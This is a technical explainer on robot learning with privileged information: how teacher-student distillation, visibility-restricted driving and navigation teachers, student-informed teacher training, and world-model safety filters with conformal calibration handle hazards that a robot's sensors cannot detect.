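Some caution does not depend on information, and a student can copy it exactly. At 1.2 metres per second, the robot in the earlier braking example needs 0.72 metres to stop. If a corner limits its view to half a metre, it cannot stop in time to avoid somebody standing just out of sight. A teacher with a fixed speed limit of 1 metre per second can stop within that half metre, and since it obeys the limit everywhere, its student will too. The limit also slows the robot in every open corridor, and the designer has to impose it because training by reward would not produce it.

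A teacher can also perform a check by accident. To move an opaque bottle, a teacher has to lift it, and a student with a force sensor in its wrist can then tell from the weight whether the bottle is full and use that to decide how to tilt it later. This works only if the informative action comes before the dangerous one, and the teacher has no reason to arrange that. For example, the shortest path round a corner runs close to the inside wall, where the corridor beyond comes into view latest, so an efficient teacher tends to lead its student along the route that gives the least warning.

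An informed teacher demonstrates checking when its task is to gather information. The oracle in *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* knows the map and moves to where a sensor would record the most about it. The student copies these movements and learns where useful views tend to be. Similarly, a teacher rewarded for inspecting a kitchen would demonstrate looking behind things, but one rewarded for carrying pans to the sink in the same kitchen would not.

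Finally, the robot has no way to check for some hazards, so imitating the teacher does not remove a check. Without a voltage tester, for example, the best student treats both of the identical cut cables as live. A distilled student falls short of that only because it averages the teacher's actions, and a reward for exploring would not help it tell the cables apart.

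## Limiting the teacher to what the student can sense

The student in the kitchen burned itself because its teacher decided whether to use the mitt based on a temperature that the student never received. One response is to withhold such information from the teacher, or keep the teacher from relying on it, so that the student can copy everything the teacher does.

Let *X* stand for everything the teacher receives. The teacher's action *A* depends on the true state *S* only through *X*, so the part of the imitation loss that no student can remove has an upper limit:

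$$I(A;S\mid H=h) \;\le\; I(X;S\mid H=h).$$

The right side measures how much *X* would add to what the student's history *h* already reveals about the state. If the student can work out *X* from its history, the right side is zero, and a good enough student can copy the teacher exactly. This doesn't mean the teacher is safe, because a careless teacher can be just as easy to copy.

### A driving expert with fewer privileges

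Early researchers improved student driving models in the CARLA simulator mainly by building better teachers. According to *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), students have since levelled off well below their teachers, so a stronger teacher no longer helps much. Nguyen and colleagues left the student unchanged and modified its teacher, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite. This program plans a route on the lane map, predicts other road users' paths from their exact positions and motion, and brakes when a predicted path leads to a collision.

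Nguyen and colleagues use the term "visibility asymmetry" for cases where the teacher reacts to something the student's sensors do not pick up. They made three changes to reduce it:

- The teacher ignores road users outside the student's camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car. The rule takes account of each road user's size, the weather and the time of day.
- It stops only for traffic lights that are within the camera's view.
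- It drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby traffic, whichever is lower, because the student is not told the limit and the signs are only sometimes in view.

The teacher may also ignore a pedestrian who is in front of the car but behind a parked van, depending on details of the visibility test. *Supplementary Material for LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues) lists an occlusion-alignment procedure, which suggests that the teacher does ignore such a pedestrian.

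Their other term, "uncertainty asymmetry", covers facts that the teacher knows exactly but the student can only estimate. Suppose the teacher wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car that is 50 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second. The car will arrive in 3.57 seconds and the turn takes 3.3 seconds, so the teacher turns with about a quarter of a second to spare. If a student copies this with a car at the same distance, but misjudges its speed as 14 metres per second when it is really 15.4, the car arrives after 3.25 seconds and hits the student.

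Nguyen and colleagues made the teacher more cautious to deal with such errors. It now brakes when a visible hazard is close, even if the exact speeds predict no collision. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, its collision check enlarges the boxes that represent the oncoming vehicles. If the enlarged box in the example started 5 metres ahead of the real bumper, the car would count as arriving after 3.21 seconds, and the teacher would wait.

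To test the new teacher, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student model, TFv5, once on driving data from the old teacher and once on the same amount of data from the new one. They scored the students on two CARLA benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. With the new teacher, the student's average score over three training runs rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The gain was larger on the long routes, where a car has more chances to make a mistake.

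The teacher's own score hardly changed, staying at 73 on Longest6 v2 and going from 97.0 to 96.8 on Bench2Drive. But the new teacher completed 93 percent of the long routes on average, compared with 100 percent for the old one. It probably reached the same score by committing fewer or less serious infractions, trading progress for safety in a way the score alone does not show.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted infractions per 100 kilometres in eight categories, including collisions with pedestrians. They report that infractions in general fell with each improvement, although route deviations rose after a later change to the student. None of the categories separates pedestrians the student could have detected from hidden ones, so it is impossible to tell from the counts whether the student became more careful about hidden people. The comparison also tests the visibility changes and the added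 caution together, so the 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 could come mostly from the slower driving and larger margins, mostly from removing reactions to invisible road users, or from both.

The final system, TFv6, scored much higher, but most of the additional gain came from changes to the student, its sensors and the amount of data:

| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 student, old teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
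| TFv5 student, new teacher | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Simpler network for planning the path | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points as input instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors and a larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |

Adding sensors gives the student more of the information the teacher has. In one version with 360-degree camera coverage, adding radar raised the Longest6 v2 score from 43 to 52. Radar measures how fast other vehicles approach, which the old teacher knew exactly and a student with only cameras has to estimate from images.

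Nguyen and colleagues also trained on a mixture of LEAD data and recordings from real roads, and scores on three real-world benchmarks rose slightly. They used only scene labels, such as vehicle positions, and left out the teacher's driving because its style differs from that of human drivers. The results therefore do not show whether the teacher's caution transfers to real roads.

### A safety filter that ignores people out of view

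Yoo and colleagues applied the same idea to a small wheeled robot with one forward-facing camera. The teacher is a control barrier filter that uses the simulator's data about the scene to correct a navigation policy's commands. The student must output the same corrected command from three recent images, the robot's speed and the policy's proposed command.

Yoo and colleagues point out that this training objective only makes sense if the student can infer the teacher's decisions from its images. They therefore restrict what the teacher uses. For walls and furniture, it receives only the nearest surface in each direction within the camera's field of view. For the person, it follows this rule:

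1. The program checks whether the person was inside the camera's field of view at any of the three moments when the student's images were taken.
2. If not, the filter leaves the person out of its calculation.
3. If so, the filter takes the person's position and velocity at the latest of those moments and estimates where they would be now if they had kept walking the same way.

For example, suppose half a second ago a person was in view, 2 metres from where the robot is now and walking towards that spot at 0.5 metres per second. The teacher estimates that the person is now 1.75 metres away. With the simple barrier from the earlier example, the robot's speed limit is 1.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.75 metres per second. If the person was out of view in all three images, the robot may drive at 1.2 metres per second, even if the person is about to step in front of it.

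The person may have changed pace since the last image, so the teacher also applies the margin for uncertain velocity mentioned earlier. Yoo and colleagues assume more uncertainty about the person's speed than about their direction, because people change pace more readily than they turn. They keep the uncertainty fixed over time so that the robot does not become too cautious when something blocks its view for long. They describe the result as a margin, not a guarantee with a known probability.

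The student also gets an output that predicts, from the images alone, whether the person is in view. The filter rarely needs to intervene, so a student could reach a low imitation loss by ignoring the images and passing most commands through unchanged. The extra output forces the image network to represent the person. Yoo and colleagues remove this output after training.

The label for this output comes from the person's position and the robot's pose. Yoo and colleagues do not mention a line-of-sight test, so a person behind a pillar but within the camera's field of view may still count as visible. The teacher would then react to someone the images don't show, and part of the information gap would remain.

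#### Results in simulation and on the robot

Yoo and colleagues built photorealistic simulations of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library from camera recordings, and trained a separate student for each. They compared the students with two earlier filters, SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF, which received the person's true position during the test. They tested each filter with three navigation policies in all three places, with 100 trials per combination.

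| Filter | Reached the goal | No collision | Hit the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 53.0% | 21.6% |
| NeRF-CBF, true position | 37.0% | 66.4% | 18.7% |
| SAFER-Splat, true position | 63.0% | 72.7% | 19.8% |
| Student, camera only | 74.0% | 86.1% | 10.8% |
| Teacher, restricted | 76.8% | 91.5% | 7.3% |

The figures are averages over the nine combinations. The student did nearly as well as its teacher and better than both filters that had the person's true position. That is weak evidence for restricting the teacher, because those two filters were designed for static scenes and don't account for the person's velocity. They also depend on a reconstructed 3D model of the scene, which can contain errors.

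When Yoo and colleagues removed only the velocity margin, the teacher hit the person in 12.1 percent of trials instead of 7.3, and the student trained on that teacher did so in 15.3 percent instead of 10.8. Collisions with walls and furniture became slightly less common, as did trials that ran out of time. The student therefore benefited from the margin even though its teacher calculated it from data the student never received. This was possible because the margin depends on how a recently visible person was moving.

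They did not test the visibility restriction separately. None of their comparisons includes an unrestricted teacher, whose filter always includes the person, so it is unclear whether its student would do worse. They also do not report how many of the remaining collisions involved a person who had just come into view.

Yoo and colleagues ran 90 trials on the real robot without the filter and 90 with it, and five people who did not appear in the training data acted as moving obstacles. The robot reached its goal in 37 trials without the filter and 62 with it. It hit a person in 29 trials without the filter and 10 with it, and ran out of time in 2 trials without the filter and 9 with it. The filter worked on hardware after training entirely in simulation, but each student had trained on a reconstruction of the place where it was tested. Yoo and colleagues leave developing a single filter that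 works in unfamiliar places to future work.

### Penalising the teacher for what the student cannot copy

Nguyen and Yoo and their colleagues decided in advance what the teacher may use. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, let the teacher keep all its information but make it pay for using it in ways the student cannot follow. Their method rests on a known limit on how much worse a student can do than its teacher:

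$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_S) \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Here *J* is a policy's expected total reward, *r*_max is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is an upper limit on the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the states the teacher visits. Researchers usually reduce ε by improving the student. Messikommer and colleagues also change the teacher, training it to maximise its reward minus the KL divergence. The formula motivates the method but is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99, *r*_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows the student to fall about 2,800 points short of the teacher, although their total rewards can't differ by more than 200.

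The KL term is a penalty in the teacher's reward, which discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student would act differently. It is also a direct training signal that pulls the teacher's actions towards the student's. Calculating the divergence would require rendering an image at every step, so Messikommer and colleagues train a third network, the proxy student, which receives the teacher's input and predicts what the student would do. Teacher, student and proxy share the last layers of their networks, which turn an internal description of the scene into an action. Only the task reward trains those layers.

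The kitchen example shows how the penalty can produce precaution. Suppose that the teacher pays λ points for each nat of disagreement, the student copies the teacher by forward KL, and both train until neither changes. The teacher then looks for the best trade between its expected cost and the information about the pan that its actions reveal:

| Penalty λ (points per nat) | Student grasps with a bare gripper | Student's expected cost |
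|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% of pans | 4.80 |
| 1 | 92% | 4.68 |
| 10 | 47% | 2.90 |
| 20 | 0% | 1.00 |

With λ = 20, the teacher uses the mitt on every pan even though it receives the temperature. Using the bare gripper every time would also remove the disagreement, but the teacher's reward penalizes burns, so it chooses the mitt. A teacher whose reward left out burns would use the bare gripper every time.

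The penalty has to be large when the hazard is rare. The teacher becomes careful everywhere when the penalty's weight reaches roughly the loss from taking the precaution divided by the probability that the hazard is present, provided that the harm is several times larger than that figure. This weight is 1/0.05 = 20 for the pans and 2/0.01 = 200 for the parked vans. A weight chosen to work for the pans would leave the car driving past nearly all the vans at full speed.

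#### A maze, a drone and a drawer

Messikommer and colleagues first tested the method in a 15-by-15 maze full of lava, with a path across it and an empty border three cells wide around it. The teacher can distinguish path from lava, but the student's input marks both only as "occupied". The teacher earns points for stepping on new path cells, so without the penalty it goes through the maze, and its students fail. With the penalty, the teacher walks around the maze because the path, though safe for the teacher, is not safe for the student. The student reached the goal in every test run.

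In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a velocity command past four pillars. The teacher received the relative position of every pillar, while the student had a camera with a limited field of view. All the teachers succeeded more than 98 percent of the time. Students trained by behaviour cloning succeeded 5 percent of the time, and those trained with DAgger 8 percent. The full method reached 46 percent, and a version that kept the shared layers but left out the penalty and the direct signal reached 38 percent. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and results for the version without the penalty varied a lot between runs, so the 8-point difference is uncertain.

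The change in behaviour is clearer. Without the penalty, the drone's camera pointed an average of 63 degrees away from its direction of travel. With the penalty, the angle was 32 degrees, and the average number of pillars in view rose from 2.6 to 3.5. The teacher doesn't need the camera, but the penalty led it to point the camera where it was flying, because the student could then predict its actions.

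In the third experiment, a robot arm had to open a drawer, but the arm tended to block the camera's view of the handle. Teachers trained with the penalty and the direct signal learned to reach for the handle from above or to lower the arm, which kept the handle visible until the gripper touched it. In the paper's table, this raised the student's success rate from 61 to 88 percent, averaged over five training runs, but the text gives 77 percent for the full method, so the exact gain is unclear. Removing only the penalty lowered success to 74 percent, and removing only the direct signal lowered it to 47 percent, with very large differences between runs.

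These experiments suggest that a teacher can learn to keep hazards in view, or to stay away from places where it can't, without a designer writing rules for either. But the drone student failed in more than half of its trials. The method also needs a teacher that learns alongside the student. Nguyen and colleagues judged joint training impractical for CARLA because it usually requires a differentiable teacher and a lot of additional simulation, while the best driving teachers are hand-written programs.

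### A teacher that receives shapes instead of exact poses

Another option is to give the teacher data that resemble the student's from the start. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned assembly tasks, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt and pushing a rod into a hole. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and received a point cloud (a set of 3D points on the surfaces of the gripper, the held part and the board) and the arm's joint positions. The student received two colour images. According to the paper, the teacher received a point cloud instead of the objects' exact positions and orientations because this narrows the gap between what the teacher and the student perceive, making the teacher easier to copy.

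An exact orientation can include distinctions that a camera can't detect. For example, a square peg looks the same after a quarter turn, but the simulator records a different orientation. If the teacher receives that orientation and its reward accepts only one, it turns the peg to match, and the student can't sense any reason for the turn. Giving the teacher a point cloud instead doesn't solve this by itself, because the reward can still favour one of the identical-looking orientations. The researchers therefore let each training episode start in any of eight equivalent orientations and accepted a successful insertion in all eight.

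On a peg-insertion task, the student succeeded in 98 percent of simulated trials, compared with about 55 percent for the student of an earlier project, OmniReset, whose teacher received exact poses. The 43-point gain can't be credited to the point cloud alone, because the new project also changed the starting positions and the reward, and trained its students with DAgger where OmniReset used behaviour cloning.

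The assembly tasks also show that matching the teacher's input to the student's does not remove the differences between simulation and the real world. In simulation, the students did about as well as their teachers on all three tasks tested on the real arm. On the real arm, the student succeeded in 94 percent of trials with a gear, 61 percent with a rod and 37.5 percent with a nut. The drop comes from differences in things such as friction and contact.

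A teacher that receives a point cloud may still have information that its student cannot sense. In *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026), the teacher receives the object's point cloud and exact state, while the student receives partial point clouds from several cameras, so the teacher can act on details that the cameras miss. A teacher that received only a point cloud would not have the pan's temperature, since surface points record shape. Whether it would become careful around pans depends on how it learns.

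### The blind corner

Withholding hazard information from the teacher can make it careful or reckless, depending on how its actions are chosen. Suppose a programmer coded the kitchen teacher to use the mitt if the pan is hotter than 50 °C. Without the temperature, the program never treats a pan as hot and always grasps with a bare gripper. The student copies it perfectly, and its expected cost is 5.00, slightly worse than the 4.80 of a student that copied the fully informed teacher.

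A teacher that learns by reward can learn caution without receiving the temperature, provided the simulator still penalizes burns. Without the mitt, it loses 100 points on one pan in 20, so it learns to use the mitt every time, for an expected loss of 1.00 point. Likewise, a reward-trained car whose map leaves out hidden pedestrians still hits them in training and learns to slow down at every van. Such a teacher is almost the same as the student, except that its input takes less computation to produce, which is one argument for training the student on reward and dropping the teacher.

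PDM-Lite and the barrier filter both follow fixed formulas, so they behave like the kitchen program. If the filter's calculation leaves out a person behind a corner, it gives no reason to slow down there, and the imitation loss doesn't penalize the student for hitting them. The visibility restriction removes the contradictory labels, but only by making full speed the correct label at every van.

Nguyen and colleagues partly make up for this with caution they added by hand. Their teacher slows down at night whether or not somebody is standing in the dark, and a student can copy this precaution exactly because its camera shows that it is dark. The same is true of rain and of junctions with oncoming traffic. But none of the rules they describe makes the teacher slow down in daylight at a corner with nobody in view, unless it counts the corner or a parked vehicle as a nearby hazard.

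*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a driving teacher that follows a recorded route and slows to a set safe speed before it reaches an area that could hide a pedestrian. It holds that speed until somebody appears, waits 0.5 seconds to imitate a driver's reaction time, and then brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. Each scene with a pedestrian has a matching scene without one, and the teacher approaches both in the same way. The student therefore gets examples of slowing down at a hidden area that turns out to be empty, which a teacher that knew this in advance would never provide.

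The safe speed follows from the distance at which a pedestrian might appear. With the same reaction time and maximum braking, a car travelling at speed *v* stops within *d* metres if

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2\times 8} \;\le\; d .$$

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead, the car has to drive at no more than 33 kilometres an hour to be able to stop in time, and at 5 metres the limit falls to about 21. To keep to these limits, the student needs only the distance to the edge of the parked van, which it can estimate from its images.

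However, someone has to write each such rule and choose its numbers, which Nguyen and colleagues list as a limitation. They used a rule-based teacher in a simulator, and their changes required tuning specific to driving. They leave open whether the approach would work with learned teachers, human demonstrations or real roads. A rule for parked vans would not help a kitchen robot. Its designer would have to write separate rules telling it to use a mitt for every pan on a hob and to assume that any opaque bottle may be full and any bare wire may be live. These rules would still miss any hazard that nobody thought of.

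The student may also attach the rule to the wrong cue. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests driving models on altered versions of familiar CARLA scenes. TransFuser++, the model design that Nguyen and colleagues call TFv5, scored 33.15 on scenes with roadworks and zero when the main warning sign was missing. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, fell from 75.74 to 56.12. *Fail2Drive* attributes the failure of TransFuser++ to its having learned the pattern that CARLA's standard roadworks produce in its laser scanner. A student trained to slow down beside parked vans could similarly learn the shape of CARLA's vans and keep its speed beside a hedge that hides just as much of the road.

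## Training on heat and touch data, running on a camera alone

Limiting the teacher leaves much of the available hazard data unused. Another approach is to train the robot's network to predict that data. The network receives only the robot's own sensor readings and learns to estimate from them what a thermal camera or a touch sensor would have recorded. Kumar and colleagues similarly trained a walking robot to estimate a code for friction and payload, and Yoo and colleagues trained a camera filter to predict whether a person was in view.

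Prediction targets affect how much evidence the network keeps from the observation history and what it learns about how temperatures change, but they cannot add to the information the robot's sensors collect.

### A model that predicts and a filter that steps in

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested the idea on a robot arm that could overheat a pan of wax or spill rice. They used a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings of a robot to predict what its sensors will record after a given action. In the wax experiments it had four parts:

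- an encoder, which compresses the images so far into a list of numbers called the latent state, *z*
- a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action
- a decoder, which turns a latent state back into images, so that training can compare them with the recorded ones
- a failure classifier, ℓ(*z*), whose output is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.

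A safety filter can then train on the model's predicted futures, without a simulator. It learns a value

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(z')]\Big\},$$

where *z′* is the next latent state after action *a*. The value is the lowest classifier score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. (The trained version also discounts later steps slightly.) Training produces a fallback policy as well, which picks the safest action in each state. When the robot runs, the filter predicts where the task policy's next action leads. If the value there is above a threshold ε, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The value therefore determines when the filter steps in, and the fallback policy determines what the robot does then.

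Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced such filters for failures that are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise in an image, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The approach assumes that the robot's observation is enough to tell whether a failure has happened, as Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. Kim and colleagues examine two ways in which a camera can fall short:

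- In an estimation gap, the danger is already there and the robot cannot infer it. Wax can be too hot before it looks any different.
- In a prediction gap, the camera shows the failure only once it happens. Rice on the table is easy to see, but an opaque bottle hides whether there is any rice to spill.

### Measuring what an image reveals

To find out in advance whether a sensor is good enough, Kim and colleagues estimate how much it reduces the uncertainty about safety. Let *Y* be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and *X* the sensor's reading. With *H* now standing for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, and not for the observation history, the quantity is

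$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)} .$$

The ratio is the share of the uncertainty that the reading removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In the invented kitchen where 5 percent of pans are hot and steam is a weak cue, the uncertainty about whether a pan is hot is 0.20 nats before looking and 0.16 after, so the ratio is 0.19.

Accuracy is a worse guide because it barely reflects how useful the steam is. Someone who calls every pan in that kitchen cold is right 95.0 percent of the time, and someone who makes the best possible use of the steam is right 95.1 percent of the time. Yet steam raises the chance that a pan is hot from 5 to 51 percent.

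The conditional entropy is hard to compute for images, so Kim and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the ratio. They freeze the world model's image encoder, train a simple linear classifier on its output to predict the label, and subtract the classifier's average error (its cross-entropy) from *H*(*Y*). They did this for the wax and for a simulated vehicle on a hot surface:

| | Camera | Infrared | Both |
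|---|---|---|---|
| Wax on the real robot | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Simulated vehicle | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

For the vehicle, the classifier was 86 percent accurate with the camera and 98 percent accurate with infrared. The camera looks far better by this measure than by the 0.18 figure.

These numbers are rough. Kim and colleagues computed the wax labels from the infrared images, so the true infrared value for wax should be 1. The measured value was 0.80, so the bound can fall short by 0.20. The wax test set also had only four recordings. The measure uses single images, while a world model can also use earlier ones. It would not reveal a prediction gap unless the label came from a later moment than the image, because a picture of spilled rice already shows that the rice has spilled.

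### Wax on a hotplate

In the wax experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and could move it only up and down. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs under human control, some safe and some not, with a colour camera and an infrared camera, and used 140 of them for training. A program marked a moment as a failure when the wax in the infrared image was brighter than a set level, which corresponds to an average temperature of 77 °C. They then trained three world models, with a filter for each:

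- The camera-only model received colour images and learned to reconstruct them.
- The infrared model received both kinds of image, in training and on the robot.
- The infrared-trained model received only colour images but had to reconstruct both kinds.

All three models learned from failure labels based on the infrared images, so even the camera-only model had hazard data in training, but only as one bit per moment.

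In each trial, the task policy held the pan over the hotplate, and the filter had to intervene. The camera-only filter lifted the pan in 15 percent of its 20 trials (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 39 percent), while the other two filters lifted it in all 20 of theirs.

The camera-only filter usually stepped in before the pan reached the failure level, at an average infrared brightness of 0.59 against a threshold of 0.75, though the spread was wide. Its fallback policy then left the pan where it was. To find the cause, Kim and colleagues gave the filter's model a recorded sequence of actions in which the arm lifts the pan. The model predicted the upward movement correctly but classified the result as a failure, so nothing steered its fallback policy toward lifting. The infrared-trained model had learned to predict what the heat would look like after each action, and it classified lifting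 as safe.

Infrared training did not help the model's encoder extract more information about the current temperature from a single image. The encoder scored 0.15 on the information measure, about as low as the camera-only model's. The filter with infrared input stepped in just below the failure level. The filter trained on infrared but running on a camera alone had learned how to respond to heat but not when a response was needed, and it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures.

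This split works because lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, whatever the temperature. The robot can learn that from recordings and apply it without knowing how hot the wax is. In the corridor, the safe direction depends on whether the crate blocks the left side or the right, which is hidden from the robot, so training data could not teach it which way to go.

#### Why the filter acted early

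A distilled student that takes its most likely action ignores any danger with a probability below 50 percent. The wax filters were more cautious, and their classifier's training loss may explain why. The loss averages the errors on safe and unsafe examples separately and then adds the two averages, so the rare unsafe moments count as much in total as the common safe ones. When an image could be either safe or unsafe, a classifier trained this way outputs "unsafe" if the image is more typical of unsafe moments than of safe ones. If 10 percent of moments are unsafe, that happens once the probability of danger passes 10 percent.

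The results on held-out recordings fit this account. About 10 percent of the recorded moments were unsafe. The camera-only classifier missed almost none of these, but it wrongly marked 13 percent of all moments as unsafe. It was right 87 percent of the time, while a program that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90 percent of the time, but for a safety filter, false alarms are better than missed hazards.

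The pan would have overheated in every trial if the robot had done nothing, so the experiment didn't penalize early or unnecessary lifts, and a filter that lifted the pan at the start of each trial would also have scored 100 percent. The wax also heats up in view of the camera, within several minutes of recorded robot behaviour, so a model with memory can learn roughly how heating progresses. If somebody had heated the pan before the robot arrived, the model would have much less information to use.

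### The vehicle that stays on the hot plate

The simulated vehicle drives on a flat surface with a round hot area in the middle. Its temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises inside the area and falls twice as fast outside it, and anything above 0.8 counts as burning. An infrared image shows the temperature directly, but the ordinary camera image doesn't show that the vehicle is burnt until it has left the hot area.

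Kim and colleagues trained filters on 4,000 random drives, then started the vehicle, cool and at a standstill, on the hot area. The filter with infrared input accelerated the vehicle off the area before it burned, while the filter with only the camera kept it there. The camera images show a failure only when a burnt vehicle comes out of the hot area, so the policy that best avoids such images keeps the vehicle inside, where it burns without the camera recording it.

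The simulator computes the true temperature from a simple formula, so complicated physics and noisy sensors cannot explain the result. The usual test scores would not have predicted it. With a short history of images, the camera-only classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.91 on the current state, compared with 0.98 for the infrared one. Yet the robot escaped the heat with the infrared filter and parked on it with the camera-only filter.

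More accurate failure labels wouldn't fix this, because the camera-only network's labels already came from the true temperature. Kim and colleagues did not train a vehicle filter to predict infrared images from camera images, so the evidence that this approach can restore the right response comes only from the wax experiment.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

The second robot task involves a prediction gap. A policy trained on demonstrations moves an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and tilting a full one spills it. One filter uses only the camera, and the other also uses a touch sensor in the gripper, which gives some evidence of whether the bottle is full. The touch sensor stays on when the robot runs, so this experiment measures how much an additional sensor helps.

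The filter here is simpler than the one for the wax. The task policy proposes 16 actions, about a second of movement. The world model predicts eight future frames, and a classifier gives each a probability of failure. If the highest probability is below a threshold ε, the robot carries out the first eight actions and the policy proposes new ones. Otherwise the arm stays still.

#### Setting the threshold

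Kim and colleagues chose ε by conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns recorded mistakes into a limit on future ones. They aimed for a false-safe rate of at most 12 percent, which means that the filter should approve no more than 12 percent of the action sequences that would cause a spill. With 50 calibration runs, it works like this:

1. Collect 50 runs that ended in a spill, and take from each the sequence of actions that caused it.
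2. Run the world model on each sequence and note the highest failure probability it gives.
3. Sort the 50 probabilities from lowest to highest.
4. Set ε to the sixth lowest.
5. On the robot, approve a sequence only if its highest failure probability is below ε.

The target determines the choice of the sixth lowest. If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible places in the ordering, so the chance that it lands below the sixth lowest is at most 6/51, or 11.8 percent. With the seventh lowest, that limit would rise to 13.7 percent.

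The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier. Such a classifier gives some real spills a very low probability, so the threshold drops to catch them. The threshold was 0.24 for the filter with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only filter, which therefore stops the robot unless the predicted chance of a spill is below 2 percent.

The false-safe rate also doesn't depend on how many bottles are full, because the calibration uses only spills. This is an advantage over distillation, where the share of hot pans in the training scenes determines how often the student uses the mitt. But the guarantee holds only if later spills resemble the recorded ones, so calibrating on one kind of bottle gives no guarantee for another.

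#### What the missing sensor costs

After calibration, both filters let a full bottle pour in 14 percent of trials, slightly above the 12 percent target. That target is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. With 50 spills, the true rate for any one set typically differs from the average by four or five percentage points.

The filters differed on empty bottles, which are always safe to tilt:

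| | Full bottle poured | Empty bottle poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

If full and empty bottles looked identical to the camera, a camera-only filter would approve pours into both equally often. The measured rates are close to that, at 14 percent for full bottles and 18 percent for empty ones. If half the bottles are full, 44 percent of the pours it approves end in a spill, compared with 50 percent without a filter. It prevents spills mainly by blocking most pours, including those into empty bottles. With touch, the share of approved pours that spill falls to 19 percent, and the robot still fills most of the empty bottles.

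Calibration can therefore make a robot careful even without the right sensor, but the robot then refuses most of its work. A stricter target makes it refuse even more. To approve only 1 percent of spills, a filter that cannot tell the bottles apart would also have to refuse about 99 percent of the empty ones. Calibrating it would also take at least 99 recorded spills. That is practical with rice, but nobody can collect 99 collisions with pedestrians, so calibrating a filter to prevent those would have to rely on a simulator.

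Part of the lost work comes from having only one safe action available, standing still. The mitt in the kitchen is a better precaution because the robot still moves the pan. Less abrupt filters can also preserve some of the work. The latent control barrier function of Nakamura and colleagues, which adjusts the task policy's actions instead of replacing them, raised the rate of safe success from 38 to 80 percent when a robot lifted an open bag. But that robot's cameras could follow the bag's contents, and a gentler correction would not help a robot tell whether a closed bottle is full.

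### From a filter to a distilled student

Kim and colleagues collected the wax and rice data on real hardware, so their privileged observations, the infrared images, came from an extra sensor rather than a simulator. A simulator could provide temperatures in thousands of different kitchens, far more variety than 180 recorded runs with one pan. But the network would then learn how heat relates to simulated images, including OmniGibson's rendered steam, and the experiments with real wax do not test whether that knowledge would transfer to a real robot.

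A filter also differs from a distilled policy in how it uses a prediction. The wax filter compares the predicted results of different actions and picks the safest. A distilled student is trained to match its teacher's action, and adding a temperature output does not change that objective. In the kitchen, such a student could correctly predict a 5 percent chance that a pan is hot and still grasp 95 percent of the pans with a bare gripper. The prediction is useful only if a filter, planner or reward acts on it and accounts for the harm a burn would do.

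Kim and colleagues used only two hardware tasks, which they chose because they could control what each sensor revealed. They note that in more complicated surroundings it is harder to say when a latent state leaves out something that matters for safety. They also have no formal guarantee for the learned parts combined. The conformal limit covers the choice of threshold in the rice task, but not the wax filters, which all used a fixed threshold of 0.3.

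### Learning from touch

Researchers have tried the same approach with touch data on tasks where contact matters, but they measured task success, not safety. The results vary with what the remaining sensors can detect.

*PTLD* starts with a policy for turning an object in a robot hand. The policy receives the object's position and orientation, first from the simulator and later from four cameras around a real hand, and compresses its inputs into a short hidden code. While the policy controls the real hand, the researchers record the code and the readings of 368 touch sensors. They then train a network to produce the code from touch and joint positions, so the deployed robot needs the touch sensors but not the cameras.

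The average error in estimating the object's change in orientation from what each network had learned was 0.95 radians (54 degrees) with joint positions alone and 0.26 radians (15 degrees) with touch. When an object slips, the fingers may keep moving as usual, so the joint history looks normal while the touch readings change. *PTLD* accordingly names "information overlap" between the privileged sensor and the deployed one as a condition for success. When the overlap is good, the student can even outperform its teacher. It did so in turning a cube, probably because the camera estimates that the teacher relied on drifted over time.

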